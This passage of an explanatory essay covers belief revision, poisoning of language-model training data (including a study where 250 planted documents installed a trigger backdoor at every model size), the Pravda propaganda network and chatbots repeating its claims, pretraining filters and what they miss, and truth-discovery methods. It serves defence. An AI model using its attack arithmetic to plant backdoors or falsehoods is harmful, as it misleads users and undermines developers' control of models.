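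This happens because a belief set contains everything that follows from its contents, including "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter". Contraction keeps that sentence because removing it isn't necessary. A belief base avoids the problem by listing only the beliefs the reader holds independently. A developer who removed a discredited page would not want its claims to return when a better page confirmed one small part of them.

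#### A large, consistent falsehood

The coherence view has the most trouble with falsehoods that agree with one another. Suppose a program has read a thousand invented pages about the engineer Weiss, including biographies, news reports and guidebooks, all naming him as the designer of the bridge. It then reads one true page, which names Moreau.

If the program follows the success postulate, it accepts that Moreau designed the bridge but changes as little else as possible, so it keeps Weiss's invented education, career and other bridges. If the program can refuse claims and the story about Weiss has become part of its core, it rejects the true page. Most of the falsehood survives in both cases. The Stanford entry acknowledges that belief revision theory is concerned with consistency rather than truth. Krestnikov's language models had a similar weakness, since they learned a coherent false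 rule about as readily as the true one.

Defenders of coherence can reply that a belief should fit with all of the program's beliefs, not just with the other invented pages. A large fiction will probably contradict other evidence, such as building permits, old photographs or the biographies of real engineers. This reply is good for well-documented subjects but much weaker for obscure ones, where a few invented pages may be the program's only source.

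Recording reasons helps only if the records show where the pages came from. If they show that all thousand pages depend on one website, the program can withdraw its trust in that site and drop the whole story at once. But if the program accepted each page separately, it would have a thousand apparently independent reasons to believe in Weiss, and the falsehood would be hard to remove under the foundations view too.

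### Ideal reasoners and degrees of belief

One of the two main ways AGM theory idealises belief is by treating belief sets as logically closed. Such sets are infinite, and a real program can't compute everything that follows from its beliefs. Levi's defence was that a belief set describes what somebody is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out. That may be a fair standard of rationality, but a programmer can't store an infinite set. Doyle concludes that practical systems of either kind have to give up most of the closure and consistency requirements.

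The second idealisation is that a program either accepts a sentence completely or doesn't accept it at all. Camargo describes one alternative, in which a program also has degrees of conviction, so that it can believe two things but hold one more firmly. The more common alternative is Bayesian. A program gives each sentence a probability, and when it learns s, the new probability of any sentence x is:

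P′(x) = P(s and x) / P(s)

After a Bayesian program learns s, it gives s a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. People do give up beliefs they were once certain of, and AGM theory can represent that. The program could instead treat any probability above 95 percent as a full belief, but then it could believe two claims without believing their conjunction. For example, each claim can have a probability of 96 percent while the conjunction has only 94 percent.

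Bayesian reasoning still suits web pages well if s is the fact that a page makes a claim. The program can be certain of that without being certain that the claim is true. Suppose it gives a probability of 5 percent to the bridge having opened in 1928. It expects a page like this one to give 1928 in 80 percent of cases if that is the right year, and in 2 percent of cases if it isn't. After reading that the bridge opened in 1928, the program calculates:

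(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.68

The page has raised the probability from 5 to 68 percent, so the program neither accepts the date outright nor ignores the page. But somebody had to supply the 80 and 2 percent, just as somebody had to supply the credible set. The result also depends on whether the sources are independent. A second, independent page with the same reliability would raise the probability to about 99 percent, but a copy of the first page should leave it at 68 percent.

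## Poisoned documents and the filters meant to stop them

A Bayesian program can recognise a copied page and leave its estimate unchanged, but pretraining has no such step. Each copy of a document shifts the model's weights again, so someone who wants a model to repeat a falsehood can publish the same story many times. Developers defend against this mainly by filtering documents before training, which is the nearest counterpart to credibility-limited revision. These filters remove whole documents, though, usually without checking their claims against anything the developer knows to be true.

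How good a filter needs to be depends on how many planted documents it takes to change a model's behaviour.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model, that would mean planting a huge amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. Their documents taught the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure.

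Models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters were pretrained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. Every combination of model size, amount of text and number of planted documents was run three times, which gave 72 models.

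The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already makes text noticeably garbled. The effect was almost the same across sizes, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, a twentyfold difference.

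Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the experiments don't demonstrate a complete attack on a chatbot.

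### A false fact has competition

These results may not apply to false facts. The trigger phrase was rare, so clean text gave the model almost no examples of anything else following it. But a model trained on a false date for a French duchy also trains on every page in its data that gives the right one.

If a model simply copied the frequencies in its training data, a false claim planted on 250 pages would get 78 percent of the probability when 70 pages stated the truth, 20 percent when 1,000 did, and 2.4 percent when 10,000 did. On this estimate, the number of documents an attacker needs grows with the number of true pages about that fact and hardly depends on the rest of the corpus. Obscure facts should therefore be much easier to displace than well-known ones.

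Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments also suggest that 250 documents are often too few, since it took thousands to give their models a plausible false belief. But the researchers set a higher standard by requiring the belief to survive questioning.

Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, inserted medical misinformation into The Pile, a popular training dataset, and found that even a small amount could produce a harmful model. Competition from true text therefore doesn't make medicine a safe subject, though the amount of competition varies widely between medical topics. In their counts for The Pile, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, while the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. A false claim about a little-known drug would probably need far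 fewer documents than one about blood pressure.

Alber and colleagues took their remedy from symbolic AI. They checked a model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a store of explicit relationships such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". The program has to find the medical claims in an answer, put each into the same form as the stored relationships, and look for a match. The check works regardless of how the model came to make the claim, and a developer can correct the graph without retraining anything.

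If the program flags only claims that contradict the graph, made-up claims about anything the graph doesn't cover will get through, which is the same weakness that the protected core has in screened revision. If the program flags every claim that the graph doesn't contain, it will flag new discoveries too. In both cases, the false belief stays in the model's weights.

Planting falsehoods doesn't always work, even for people with full control of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep models ignorant of biology that might help somebody build a weapon. They had another model rewrite 24,453 biology papers to contain errors in one experiment, then added the results to the last phase of pretraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the models' scores on the dangerous material.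 The researchers suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that didn't add up to a coherent belief. That would fit Krestnikov's finding that models learn a consistent false rule much more readily than scattered mistakes.

### How damage grows with the poisoned share

Poisoned text can also make a model worse at everything else. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of models, one on clean text and one on text of which a share ε was corrupted. They tested both on clean text and defined the damage as

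Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

The damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where the exponent a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training length.

A simple argument predicts an exponent of exactly 2. If the training loss changes smoothly as poison is added, a small share ε of poison moves the model's parameters away from their best values by a distance proportional to ε. The loss is bowl-shaped around those values, so it rises with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, so some part of the process must not be smooth.

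The explanation uses a simplified learner, a form of linear regression, for which a few rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The learner caps the influence of any one example. A high cap preserves more of that information but lets each poisoned example do more harm, so the best cap depends on ε. If q describes how quickly extreme examples become rare, the exponent is 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful and q/(q + 2) when the number of quantities to learn stays in proportion to the number of examples.

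The exponent determines how much a filter helps. Suppose that q is 4 and a filter cuts the poisoned share to a fiftieth of what it was:

| Case | Exponent | Damage falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss | 2 | 2,500 |
| Plentiful data | 1.5 | about 350 |
| Data in proportion to the quantities learned | 0.67 | about 14 |

In the last case, a small amount of poisoned data left after filtering still does a fair amount of harm. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that their results for a simplified learner also apply to real language models, and they provide some numerical support.

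The theory is compatible with Souly and colleagues' results because the two concern different kinds of harm. A model can predict ordinary text almost perfectly and still contain a backdoor, so a developer can't rely on a drop in general quality to reveal a small number of planted documents.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that several organisations suspect of trying to influence language models. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, described it in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, copied from Russian state media and similar sources. One of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month, which suggests human readers were not the main target.

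NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt written to elicit misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of the 450 responses, refuted it in 48 percent and gave no useful answer in 18 percent.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern.

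| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two rates of repetition aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard designed a third of its prompts to make the chatbot misbehave, and counted a false claim as repeated even if the chatbot added a warning. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts. Their own 13 prompts included three about broad claims that the press had already widely debunked, which are probably easier for a chatbot to reject. The choice of chatbot also mattered, as Gemini 2.5 Flash supported the false claims in 13.5 percent of its responses.

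Alyukov and colleagues also disagree with NewsGuard about why chatbots cite the network. Nearly all of the 34 responses that cited it came from prompts about obscure details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. They attribute this to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages, so a chatbot that searches the web uses whatever it finds. They argue that if the network had changed the models themselves, its influence should have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

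Search is a better explanation than training for most of these citations. In one of NewsGuard's own examples, a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before the audit came out, which is too recent for pretraining. But the concentration on obscure subjects is weaker evidence that planting doesn't work, because a planted claim should do best where few true pages compete with it, whether it reaches the model through training or search. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may sometimes create data voids deliberately.

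Chatbots may have improved soon afterwards. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that they failed to counter the network's claims 24 percent of the time. The comparable figure from the earlier audit is 52 percent. Both figures count non-answers as failures, but the two audits may have tested different claims.

#### Evidence from the training data

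DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. (DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.) The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This is still a tiny part of an archive that collects roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release, but it shows that the network's text now reaches a source of training data.

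Nobody could yet tell whether this text had changed a model. DFRLab needed a large model without assistant training and chose Llama 3.1 405B. That model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab tested older propaganda instead. Given the opening sentence of a January 2023 article about biological laboratories in Ukraine, from the Russian state outlet RT, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model did not reproduce text from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages.

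A model therefore won't necessarily memorise a document just because it is in the archive. Developers remove duplicates and apply their own filters, and chance may play a part. Even a model that has memorised the RT article well enough to complete it could contradict the article's claims when asked about them. DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to skew future models and cites the 250-document result in support, but that result concerned triggers, and models also train on a great deal of other reporting on the war, which could counteract the Pravda pages.

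A model's views are also hard to predict from the kind of text it learned from. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open models built on the same base model and fine-tuned for different language communities. It asked each model, in Ukrainian, Russian and English, about ten disputed wartime narratives. The model for Russian speakers rejected Russian disinformation most strongly, and the one for Ukrainian speakers resisted it least when the questions were in Russian.

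### What filters detect

At least one developer has tried to keep the network out of its training data. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They filtered its training text in several stages:

1. They removed pages from blocked websites, including the Pravda network and other sites restricted under EU law.
2. They removed repeated text. A paragraph counted as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had appeared before.
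3. They applied rules about style, removing documents with fewer than 50 words, for example, or with too many capital letters or digits.
4. They sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topics, according to which words tend to occur together, and removed topics related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues. This took out about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

Many developers also use a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by how closely they resemble examples of good text. O'Brien and colleagues' main source of web pages had been filtered for quality by a model before they applied their own filter.

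None of these methods checks whether a document is true:

| Filter | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Website blocklist | A known address | The same story on a new or unlisted site |
| Duplicate removal | Repeated wording | The same claim in different words |
| Style rules | Spam and damaged text | A tidy page with a false claim |
| Quality classifier | Resemblance to good writing | A well-written falsehood |
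| Topic filter | The subject | A falsehood about any other subject |

Each filter can also remove true documents. The topic filter would remove an accurate history of the war in Ukraine, just as it would a false one. The website blocklist comes closest to judging credibility, because someone has looked at the source and decided not to trust it. But NewsGuard notes that the network keeps adding new web addresses and that its stories also appear on the sites it copies from.

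Duplicate removal helps against planted text because it helps prevent one story from counting many times. If a thousand pages named Weiss as the designer of a bridge and shared most of their wording, duplicate removal would leave only a few.

Bergmanis and colleagues defend the topic filter by arguing that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war. Most Russian-language text comes from Russia, so the number of pages supporting the official view is weak evidence of how many people independently hold it. This is a good reason not to trust the majority. However, the researchers acknowledge that the filter may have removed cultural and social detail. They didn't train a comparison model without the filter or test the finished model for political bias, so it is unclear whether the filtering made the model's answers more accurate.

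### A filter with 98 percent recall

O'Brien and colleagues give much better evidence about what a topic filter can do, because they trained models with and without one. Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 biological terms. The second uses a small language model to review the flagged documents and keeps those it classifies as harmless. A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip the second stage and remove every flagged document.

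The word list caught 98 percent of the bad documents (its recall), but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were bad (its precision). Used alone on the real training data, it removed 8.42 percent of documents, or about 35 million.

Even so, the filter worked well for its purpose. Accuracy on questions about the dangerous material, which the model had to answer without seeing the options, fell from 36.3 to 24.4 percent, about what guessing would give. The average score on four general tests hardly changed, from 56.1 to 55.5 percent. Using both stages throughout gave 25.7 percent on the dangerous material and 57.4 percent on the general tests.

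The filtered models also resisted learning the material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than models that had learned it and were then trained to suppress it. This durability is an advantage of rejecting a claim before training, whereas model editing often left the old fact in the weights.

The same recall looks less reassuring against poisoning. If a filter catches 98 percent of planted documents, 2 percent get through. To leave 250 in the training data, an attacker would have to plant

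250 / (1 − 0.98) = 12,500

documents. The Pravda network publishes about 10,000 articles a day. Raising recall to 99.8 percent would raise the number to 125,000. The filter still helps a great deal against a small attack, since it would reduce 250 planted documents to about five, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

A filter is less precise when bad documents are this rare. The targeted material made up more than a third of O'Brien and colleagues' test set. If the 12,500 planted documents were the only bad ones in the corpus of 410 million, and a filter caught 98 percent of them while removing 35 million documents in total, only about one removed document in 2,800 would be bad.

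This arithmetic assumes that every planted document has the same independent chance of getting through. Real ones often resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Also, the 98 percent figure is for biology papers whose authors weren't trying to avoid a filter, and the same word list wouldn't catch false pages about a bridge.

Adding a second filter can help, depending on how a developer combines it with the first. If the second filter also had 98 percent recall and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, removing whatever either one flagged would cut 12,500 documents to five, but it would also remove more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter removes a document only if both stages flag it, which saves harmless text but lets more of the targeted material through.

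### Reasons to keep some bad text

General scores changed little, which suggests that removing 8 percent of the documents did little harm overall. But standard tests could easily miss a loss of knowledge about a narrow subject, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much data may have effects the tests don't measure.

A second objection is that a model may need exposure to bad text to avoid imitating it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. Both teams suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it effectively. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from Maini and colleagues' study and found that filtering didn't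 consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning attacks.

They reconcile this with their own results by distinguishing knowledge from tendencies. A model can learn a detailed laboratory fact only from the few documents that contain it, so removing them keeps the model from learning it. But a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request, so removing examples doesn't prevent the behaviour and may make it harder to train away. This explanation is plausible, but the studies used different models and different kinds of text, and nobody has tested it in a single experiment.

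False claims seem to fall on both sides of this distinction. A specific fabrication, such as Weiss's career, is like a laboratory fact because a model that never reads about it can't repeat it from memory. But to recognise a common myth, a model has to know both the myth and what is wrong with it. Articles that debunk a myth repeat its key words, so a word list or topic filter will often remove them along with the pages that spread it.

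Removing a whole subject could therefore create a data void inside the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about the dangerous biology when the prompt included the relevant passage. Similarly, a chatbot that had learned nothing about the war in Ukraine could still find a Pravda article by searching, but it would have less knowledge to check the article against. Heavy filtering by subject might make such a chatbot easier to mislead, though this remains to be tested.

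Developers can avoid much of this problem by filtering out documents from unreliable sources, which leaves accurate reports and debunkings in place. They could also keep doubtful text but restrict which parameters it changes, a method called gradient routing that is meant to tolerate some labelling mistakes. Both approaches require deciding which documents to distrust. Bergmanis and colleagues were able to take part of their blocklist from European regulators, but no regulator has assessed most of the websites in a training set.

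## Truth discovery: judging claims and sources together

A program can estimate the reliability of websites that nobody has assessed by comparing their claims. This is circular, because judging a site requires working out which claims are true, and the main evidence for a claim is the reliability of the sites that make it. Truth discovery is the attempt to estimate the truth of claims and the reliability of sites at the same time.

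Majority voting avoids the circle by treating all sites as equally reliable, but it often fails. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) give the example of searching for the height of Mount Everest. The most common answer in the results was 29,035 feet, but Wikipedia had the correct one, 29,029 feet.

### Two steps, repeated

Most methods start with a guess about the sources, usually that they all deserve equal trust, and then alternate between two steps. In a simple version, these are:

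1. Score each answer. Add up the trust of the sites that give it, then divide by the total trust of all the sites that answer the question.
2. Update each site's trust to the average score of its answers.

The program repeats the steps until the numbers barely change. Published methods use more elaborate formulas, but the loop is much the same.

Suppose four websites answer three questions about the disputed bridge. The correct answers, which the program isn't given, are 1931, Moreau and 90 metres.

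| Site | Year opened | Designer | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1931 | Moreau | 90 m |
| 2 | 1931 | Moreau | 80 m |
| 3 | 1931 | Weiss | 90 m |
| 4 | 1928 | Weiss | 120 m |

Each site starts with a trust of 1. Three of the four sites give 1931, so that answer scores 0.75 in the first round. Moreau and Weiss tie at 0.50, and 90 metres also scores 0.50. Site 1's answers score 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50, so its trust becomes their average, 0.58. Site 3 also gets 0.58, Site 2 gets 0.50 and Site 4 gets 0.33.

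In the second round, Sites 1 and 2 together have 1.08 of the total trust of 2.00, so Moreau's score rises to 0.54 and Weiss's falls to 0.46. A majority vote could only have broken this tie at random. The program breaks it correctly because Site 4 disagreed with every other site about the year and the length, so its answer about the designer now counts for less.

### Two copies of a wrong page

Now suppose that Sites 5 and 6 copy all three of Site 4's answers. The program runs again from equal trust, without knowing about the copying:

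| | Four sites, round 1 | Four sites, round 2 | Six sites, round 1 | Six sites, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score of each answer** | | | | |
| 1931 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1928 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Moreau | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Weiss | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 90 m | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 80 m | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 120 m | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
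| **Trust in each site after the round** | | | | |
| Site 1 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Site 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Site 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Site 4 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Sites 5 and 6 | – | – | 0.56 | 0.63 |

All three results are now wrong, and Site 4, the worst of the original sites, shares the highest trust with its two copies. A majority vote would have got the designer and the length wrong but left the year tied. Estimating trust makes the damage from copying worse, because the copies agree with each other and so appear reliable, which leads the program to break the tie in favour of the false date.

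False claims do spread across several sites. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, proposed a way to detect copying from the answers alone. A question usually has one right answer but many possible wrong ones, so two independent sites will often agree on the truth and rarely make the same mistake. Suppose that sites make errors 20 percent of the time, that each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier takes 80 percent of its answers from the other site. Their formulas then give these probabilities for a single question:

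| Two sites give | If independent | If one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 64% | 76.8% | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | Multiplied by about 40 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | Divided by 5 |

If the program starts with a 20 percent probability of copying, three shared right answers raise it to only 30 percent, while three shared wrong answers raise it to more than 99.9 percent. The program can then give the copied answers less weight.

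This is circular too, because detecting copying requires estimating which answers are wrong. In the example with six sites, the program would rate Weiss and 120 metres as probably right after one round, so the matching answers would look like weak evidence of copying. The proposed algorithm therefore repeatedly revises its estimates of the truth and the copying together. The paper illustrates this with five sources that list where five researchers work. Two of the sources copy a third, and a majority vote is wrong about three of the researchers. Discounting the copies corrects two of those errors, and weighting the sources by accuracy corrects the last.

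### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

The largest of these applications, Google's *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), used 16 extraction programs to collect 2.8 billion facts from more than 2 billion web pages. Each fact had three parts, as in "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

A false fact could come from a page or from an extractor misreading it, and extractor errors were far more common. A method that ignored the difference would distrust many accurate pages. The paper's example has eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. The extractors make so many mistakes that between them they report each nationality 12 times.

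To separate the two kinds of error, the method alternates between three estimates:

1. It estimates what each page really states. Reports from reliable extractors count for more, and so does their silence. When one poor extractor reports "USA" from a page where three better ones don't, the method concludes that the page doesn't state it.
2. It estimates which answer is true, giving more weight to accurate pages.
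3. It updates the accuracy of each page and the reliability of each extractor.

For the second estimate, a page with accuracy A multiplies the weight of its answer by nA/(1 − A), where n is the number of possible wrong answers. If n is 10 and every page has an accuracy of 0.6, each page multiplies the weight by 15. "American" appears on four pages and has a weight of 15⁴, or 50,625, while "Kenyan" appears on two and has a weight of 15², or 225. The other nine possible answers appear on no page and have a weight of 1 each. The probability that Obama is American is therefore 99.5 percent, although the raw extractions were tied.

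This formula can also favor a claim made by a minority of pages. One page with an accuracy of 0.95 has a weight of 190, while two pages with an accuracy of 0.5 have a combined weight of 100. But if three copies of a Kenyan page were counted as independent, they would raise the probability of the false answer to about 94 percent. The researchers knew that some websites copy from others, but detecting copying across billions of sources remained an unsolved problem.

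The extractors found only one fact on each of more than a billion pages, too few to judge a page by, so one version of the method merged such pages with others from the same website. The researchers could score the 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites that had, by the method's estimate, at least five correctly extracted facts.

The researchers compared the trust scores with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's popularity based on the links pointing to it. The two were almost unrelated across 2,000 randomly chosen websites. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. The researchers also checked by hand 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 to be trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5, so the method could find accurate sites that few others linked to.

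Twelve of the 100 sites failed partly because too many of the sampled facts were trivial, as when a site about Hindi films mostly states that the films are in Hindi. This weakness is serious because a site could publish thousands of trivial, true facts to earn a high score and then add a few false claims about something that matters.

It is unclear whether Google ever used the method to rank search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Fact Rank* (2015) reported great interest in the paper among people who try to improve websites' rankings. *What is Knowledge-Based Trust?*, an undated page from the search marketing company BrightEdge, says the method was not yet in use. The paper presents the score as a signal that could complement PageRank.

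### Sources that are experts on some subjects

A single trust score can mislead when a site is accurate about films but unreliable about medicine. Singleton and Booth instead ask which subjects each source is an expert on. They combine truth discovery with a form of belief revision that does not assume the success postulate. Their method takes a list of reports, each recording who claimed what about which case, and produces beliefs about both the cases and the sources.

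They assume that sources are honest, make false reports only about subjects outside their expertise, and have the same expertise in every case. In their hospital example, the blood test is completely reliable. Dr. A contradicts it by reporting that patient 1 doesn't have condition X, so Dr. A is not an expert on X. When Dr. A says that patient 2 has X and Dr. B disagrees, there is no evidence against Dr. B's expertise. A program that treats sources as experts until it has evidence otherwise will therefore accept Dr. B's report.

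The program can establish that Dr. A lacks expertise on X, but its conclusion that Dr. B has it is provisional, and a later blood test could overturn it. Without the first blood test, the program could establish only that the two doctors can't both be experts. A reliable source can therefore help with cases it has never examined, provided that the other sources have also reported on cases it has examined.

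Dr. A may still be an expert on something else. Suppose Dr. A had reported that patient 1 has condition Y but not X. One of Singleton and Booth's methods accepts that the patient has Y but rejects the claim that the patient doesn't have X. Unlike selective revision, it uses the reports to determine which part to keep. Another of their methods measures expertise differently and accepts neither part, so the result depends on how expertise is measured, which the reports don't settle.

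The order of the reports does not affect the program's conclusions. If it learns of Dr. A's mistake last, it re-evaluates patient 2 and reaches the same conclusion as if it had known from the start. This would suit a program that reads web pages, since the order in which it finds them is no evidence of which are true. The rule assumes that each case describes a fixed state of the world, so a town's population in two different years would count as two cases.

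It is harder to settle how readily a program should believe an unopposed report. Suppose there is no blood test, the doctors disagree about patient 1, and only Dr. A reports on patient 2. It seems reasonable to accept that report, as there is no reason to reject it. But Singleton and Booth prove that a program can't always do this if it ranks all the possibilities before it receives any reports, treats the doctors alike and prefers possibilities in which they have more expertise. They propose another method, which scores each possibility by how well it fits the reports. A program using this method does accept Dr. A's report, but it can also change its beliefs when a source merely repeats itself, which would be a drawback on the web.

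The assumption of honesty also limits what the framework can do about planted text, because the framework can't represent someone who knows a subject well and lies about it. The framework has no degrees of expertise either, so a doctor who is right about X 90 percent of the time doesn't count as an expert on X.

### How the methods perform in practice

Truth discovery works best when the sources are independent, their claims are comparable, and each claim can be traced to its source. It also helps if a few claims are already known to be true. Several tests show what happens when these conditions fail.

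#### Copying

Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, collected flight times and gates from 38 websites in December 2011 and share data from 55 websites in July 2011. They used the airlines' own sites to check the flight answers, and a vote among five well-known financial sites to check the stock answers. They then compared majority voting with 15 methods that estimate trust, including these:

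| Method | Flights | Flights, given each site's measured accuracy | Stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 86.4 | – | 90.8 |
| 3-Estimates | 70.8 | 87.0 | 90.5 |
| TruthFinder | 79.3 | 95.7 | 91.1 |
| AccuPr | 86.8 | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| AccuCopy, which looks for copying | 94.3 | 96.0 | 89.2 |

*Percentage of answers that were correct, on one day's data.*

On the flight data, 11 of the 15 methods did worse than voting because, as in the example with six sites, several groups of sites shared their data. One group of five sites was 71 percent accurate, and another group of four was only 53 percent accurate. Because the sites in a group agreed with each other, the methods overrated them and underrated the sites that were right. When the researchers supplied each site's measured accuracy, all 15 methods beat voting. Keeping only one site from each group raised the accuracy of voting to 92.7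 percent.

AccuCopy had the best result on flights but did worse than voting on stocks. Its test for copying counted even tiny differences from the truth as errors, so sites that gave the same almost correct number looked like copiers. For most methods, accuracy on the flight data peaked with the nine best sites and fell once the researchers added poor sites that copied each other.

#### Unreliable majorities

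Even without copying, most methods need a reasonable number of good sources. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, tested 12 algorithms on simulated data in which 80 percent of the sources were always wrong. When the sources gave only a few different answers to each question, most algorithms did worse than random guessing. They generally improved as the number of answers grew, probably because the wrong sources then agreed with each other less often.

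On five real data sets, the best algorithm for each set beat majority voting by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points, or 3.2 on average. The researchers didn't consider this a clear benefit, given how much longer the algorithms took. Newer methods may do better, but a majority that agrees on something false would still be a problem.

#### Claims about different things

Two sites can also appear to disagree because they mean different things. In a sample of conflicts from the stock data, Li and colleagues attributed 46 percent to ambiguous terms, such as a dividend that could cover a quarter or a year. Some flight sites gave the takeoff time as the departure time, while most gave the time when the plane left the gate. Bloomberg scored only 83 percent on the stock data, possibly because it defined some statistics differently from the other sites. A program that counted these differences as errors would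 trust a careful source less than it should.

#### Starting from known facts

Li and colleagues note in their survey that a method that starts by trusting all sources equally relies on the majority, and that even a small set of known truths can improve the results. In Knowledge-Based Trust, Dong and colleagues estimated each page's starting accuracy by checking its facts against Freebase, a public database, instead of giving every page the same value. This reduced the average squared error of the method's probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. But Freebase also supplied much of the answer key, so the test may overstate the benefit.

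Known facts are least useful for judging a site that has no history. If new sites start with the same default trust as other sites, a person who plants falsehoods can keep opening new ones, much as the Pravda network keeps adding web addresses. A program could give new sites very little trust until they have made enough claims to check, but it would then ignore some good sites.

All of these methods also require information about which claims came from the same source. In ordinary pretraining, a language model often receives the text of a page without its web address, so it can't reliably connect a false claim on one page with the other pages on the same site.

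## Training with labels that say where text came from

Developers can tell a model where each document came from by putting a label, such as the web address, in front of it. Researchers call this metadata conditioning, because the model learns to predict a text given some information about it. But the address doesn't show whether a site is accurate, and ordinary training, unlike truth discovery, has no step for estimating accuracy. If a model learns less from unreliable sources, it must do so as a side effect of learning to predict text.

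### Tags with a good or bad record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether this side effect occurs. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of their names with random aliases. A definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" stated that the alias xyz stood for Cleopatra. Separate documents asked what xyz did and gave the answer, "Queen".

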